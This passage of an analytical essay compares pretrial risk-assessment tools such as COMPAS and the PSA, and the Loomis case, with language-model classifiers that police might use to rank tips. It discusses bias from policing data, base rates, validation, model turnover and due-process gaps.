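The problem of secrecy carries over, and it may do more harm with language models. A court that followed *Loomis* might tell the boy with the tripod that he can check the input, since he knows what he wrote. Checking the input can't settle his case, because he disputes what "light up the gym" means, not whether he wrote it. A court order to disclose the method would also achieve less, because a language model's weights, unlike the weighting that Northpointe kept secret, don't explain a result.

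Police records can distort both risk-assessment algorithms and language model classifiers. In an example Pollanen calculates, two groups commit violent offences at the same rate, 3 per cent, and a tool counts ten risk markers such as past arrests. Among people who won't offend, each marker applies to 15 per cent of the group that police watch less and 35 per cent of the group they watch more. The tool's flags are then right 64 per cent of the time in the less-watched group and 11 per cent in the other. Converting the scores to a different scale can't fix this, because it leaves everyone ranked in the same order.

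The exact figures depend on Pollanen's assumptions, but a tip classifier would have the same problem if its prompt included earlier tips or police visits. It would rate a boy as more dangerous each time his neighbours reported him. A classifier that is given only the current tip avoids this problem, though it can still pick up prejudice from its training text, as the dialect experiments suggest.

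Rare events are hard to predict for both risk-assessment algorithms and language model classifiers. Pollanen measures a tool by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of genuine cases it flags divided by the share of harmless cases it flags. If 3 per cent of cases are genuine, the ratio must be about 32 for half of all flags to be right. He estimates that current risk scores reach between two and six. The classifier in the example of 10,000 tips has a ratio of 18, but genuine tips are so rare that it would need a ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be right.

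The risk of too much deference also carries over, though in field studies judges in Dane County and Utah moved only modestly towards the score, and those in Kentucky drifted back to their old habits. One possible reason, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), is that a score that misrepresents a risk can damage the standing of the official who relies on it. Officers might resist labels in the same way, and automation bias may be weaker among experienced staff than critics fear. But officers have less opportunity to resist than judges, who can disregard a score and rely on the rest of the file. An officer can't easily disregard the order of a queue of tips, because she hasn't seen the ones at the back.

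### Where the comparison breaks down

A risk score uses the same few facts about everyone. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has nine inputs, which don't include race or sex, so a defence lawyer can list everything that could have affected the result. When a model classifies free text, any word might affect the result, including a name, a swear word or a bit of dialect, so no lawyer could list every possible influence in advance.

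Many risk scores have also had more testing than language model classifiers. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) checked how well the PSA predicted missed court dates and new arrests in one South Dakota county, and tested the results by race and gender. Defendants can use such figures in their arguments, although validation does not make a tool good, and the PSA achieved little in Dane County. No police force appears to have published any such figures for a triage prompt. Wisconsin had no local study of COMPAS when the court decided *Loomis*, and the court thought this serious enough to require a written caution.

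Risk-assessment tools also change slowly. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes an Oregon regulation that names the version of each tool officials may use, including one from 2013 and two from 2005. A similar regulation would work for a language model only if police could keep using the same model, and commercial models may disappear within two years. ProPublica needed two years of arrest records to judge COMPAS. A police force that waited that long to see which tips were genuine might finish its study after the supplier had withdrawn the model. It could run the old tips through the new model only if it had kept their text.

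The most important difference for due process is when each tool is used. Loomis had a copy of his score, a lawyer, a judge who had to give reasons, and later an expert who testified that judges knew too little about how COMPAS worked. He lost, but he could make his case. The boy has none of these when a model ranks the tip about him. The Wisconsin warnings would not reach anyone at that stage either, because they go in a report to a judge. Even the Utah judges, who held no hearing, knew whom they were deciding about and signed a decision.

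These distinctions may become less clear. FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's inventory lists PATTERN, a tool that predicts reoffending by federal prisoners, as "agentic" AI, a term usually used for systems that carry out tasks with some independence. If agencies add language models to risk scoring, a single score could combine a secret weighting of a defendant's record with an unpredictable reading of the defendant's words.

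### Advantages of a model that can read

A language model can take account of context that a fixed score leaves out. The PSA gives two people of the same age with the same charges and record the same score, whatever happened on the night of the arrest. In Utah, the judge also had an officer's sworn account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two, which the PSA ignored. A model could read it, along with an explanation from the defence. The boy would benefit from this if the police included the messages about the school dance. (Imai and colleagues used a language model to take the officers' accounts into consideration in their statistical analysis, but not to advise judges.)

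Outsiders with access to a language model can also test it easily by changing its input, as the boy's expert did. ProPublica couldn't see inside COMPAS, so it had to request public records and match thousands of names to criminal cases. This is less of an advantage over the PSA, because its formula is public and a lawyer can work out the effect of one more conviction by hand. But changing a defendant's race would not change his PSA score, because race isn't an input, though his criminal record may already reflect heavier policing. Similarly, editing a tip can reveal the effect of a name or a dialect, but not whether neighbours report some boys more readily than others.

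Another inexpensive test is to run a model on past cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked the 2024 model Llama 3 to decide the Dane County cases using the same information as the PSA. Their prompt told it that it was a judge and should require cash bail if the risks of missed court dates or new crime were "too high". The model required unnecessary bail much more often than the real judge did, and its rate of missed risks was not clearly different. The prompt never defined "too high", so another wording might have produced more lenient decisions. The model also received only 12 facts about each person and no account of the arrest, so the experiment didn't test whether reading the context would have helped.
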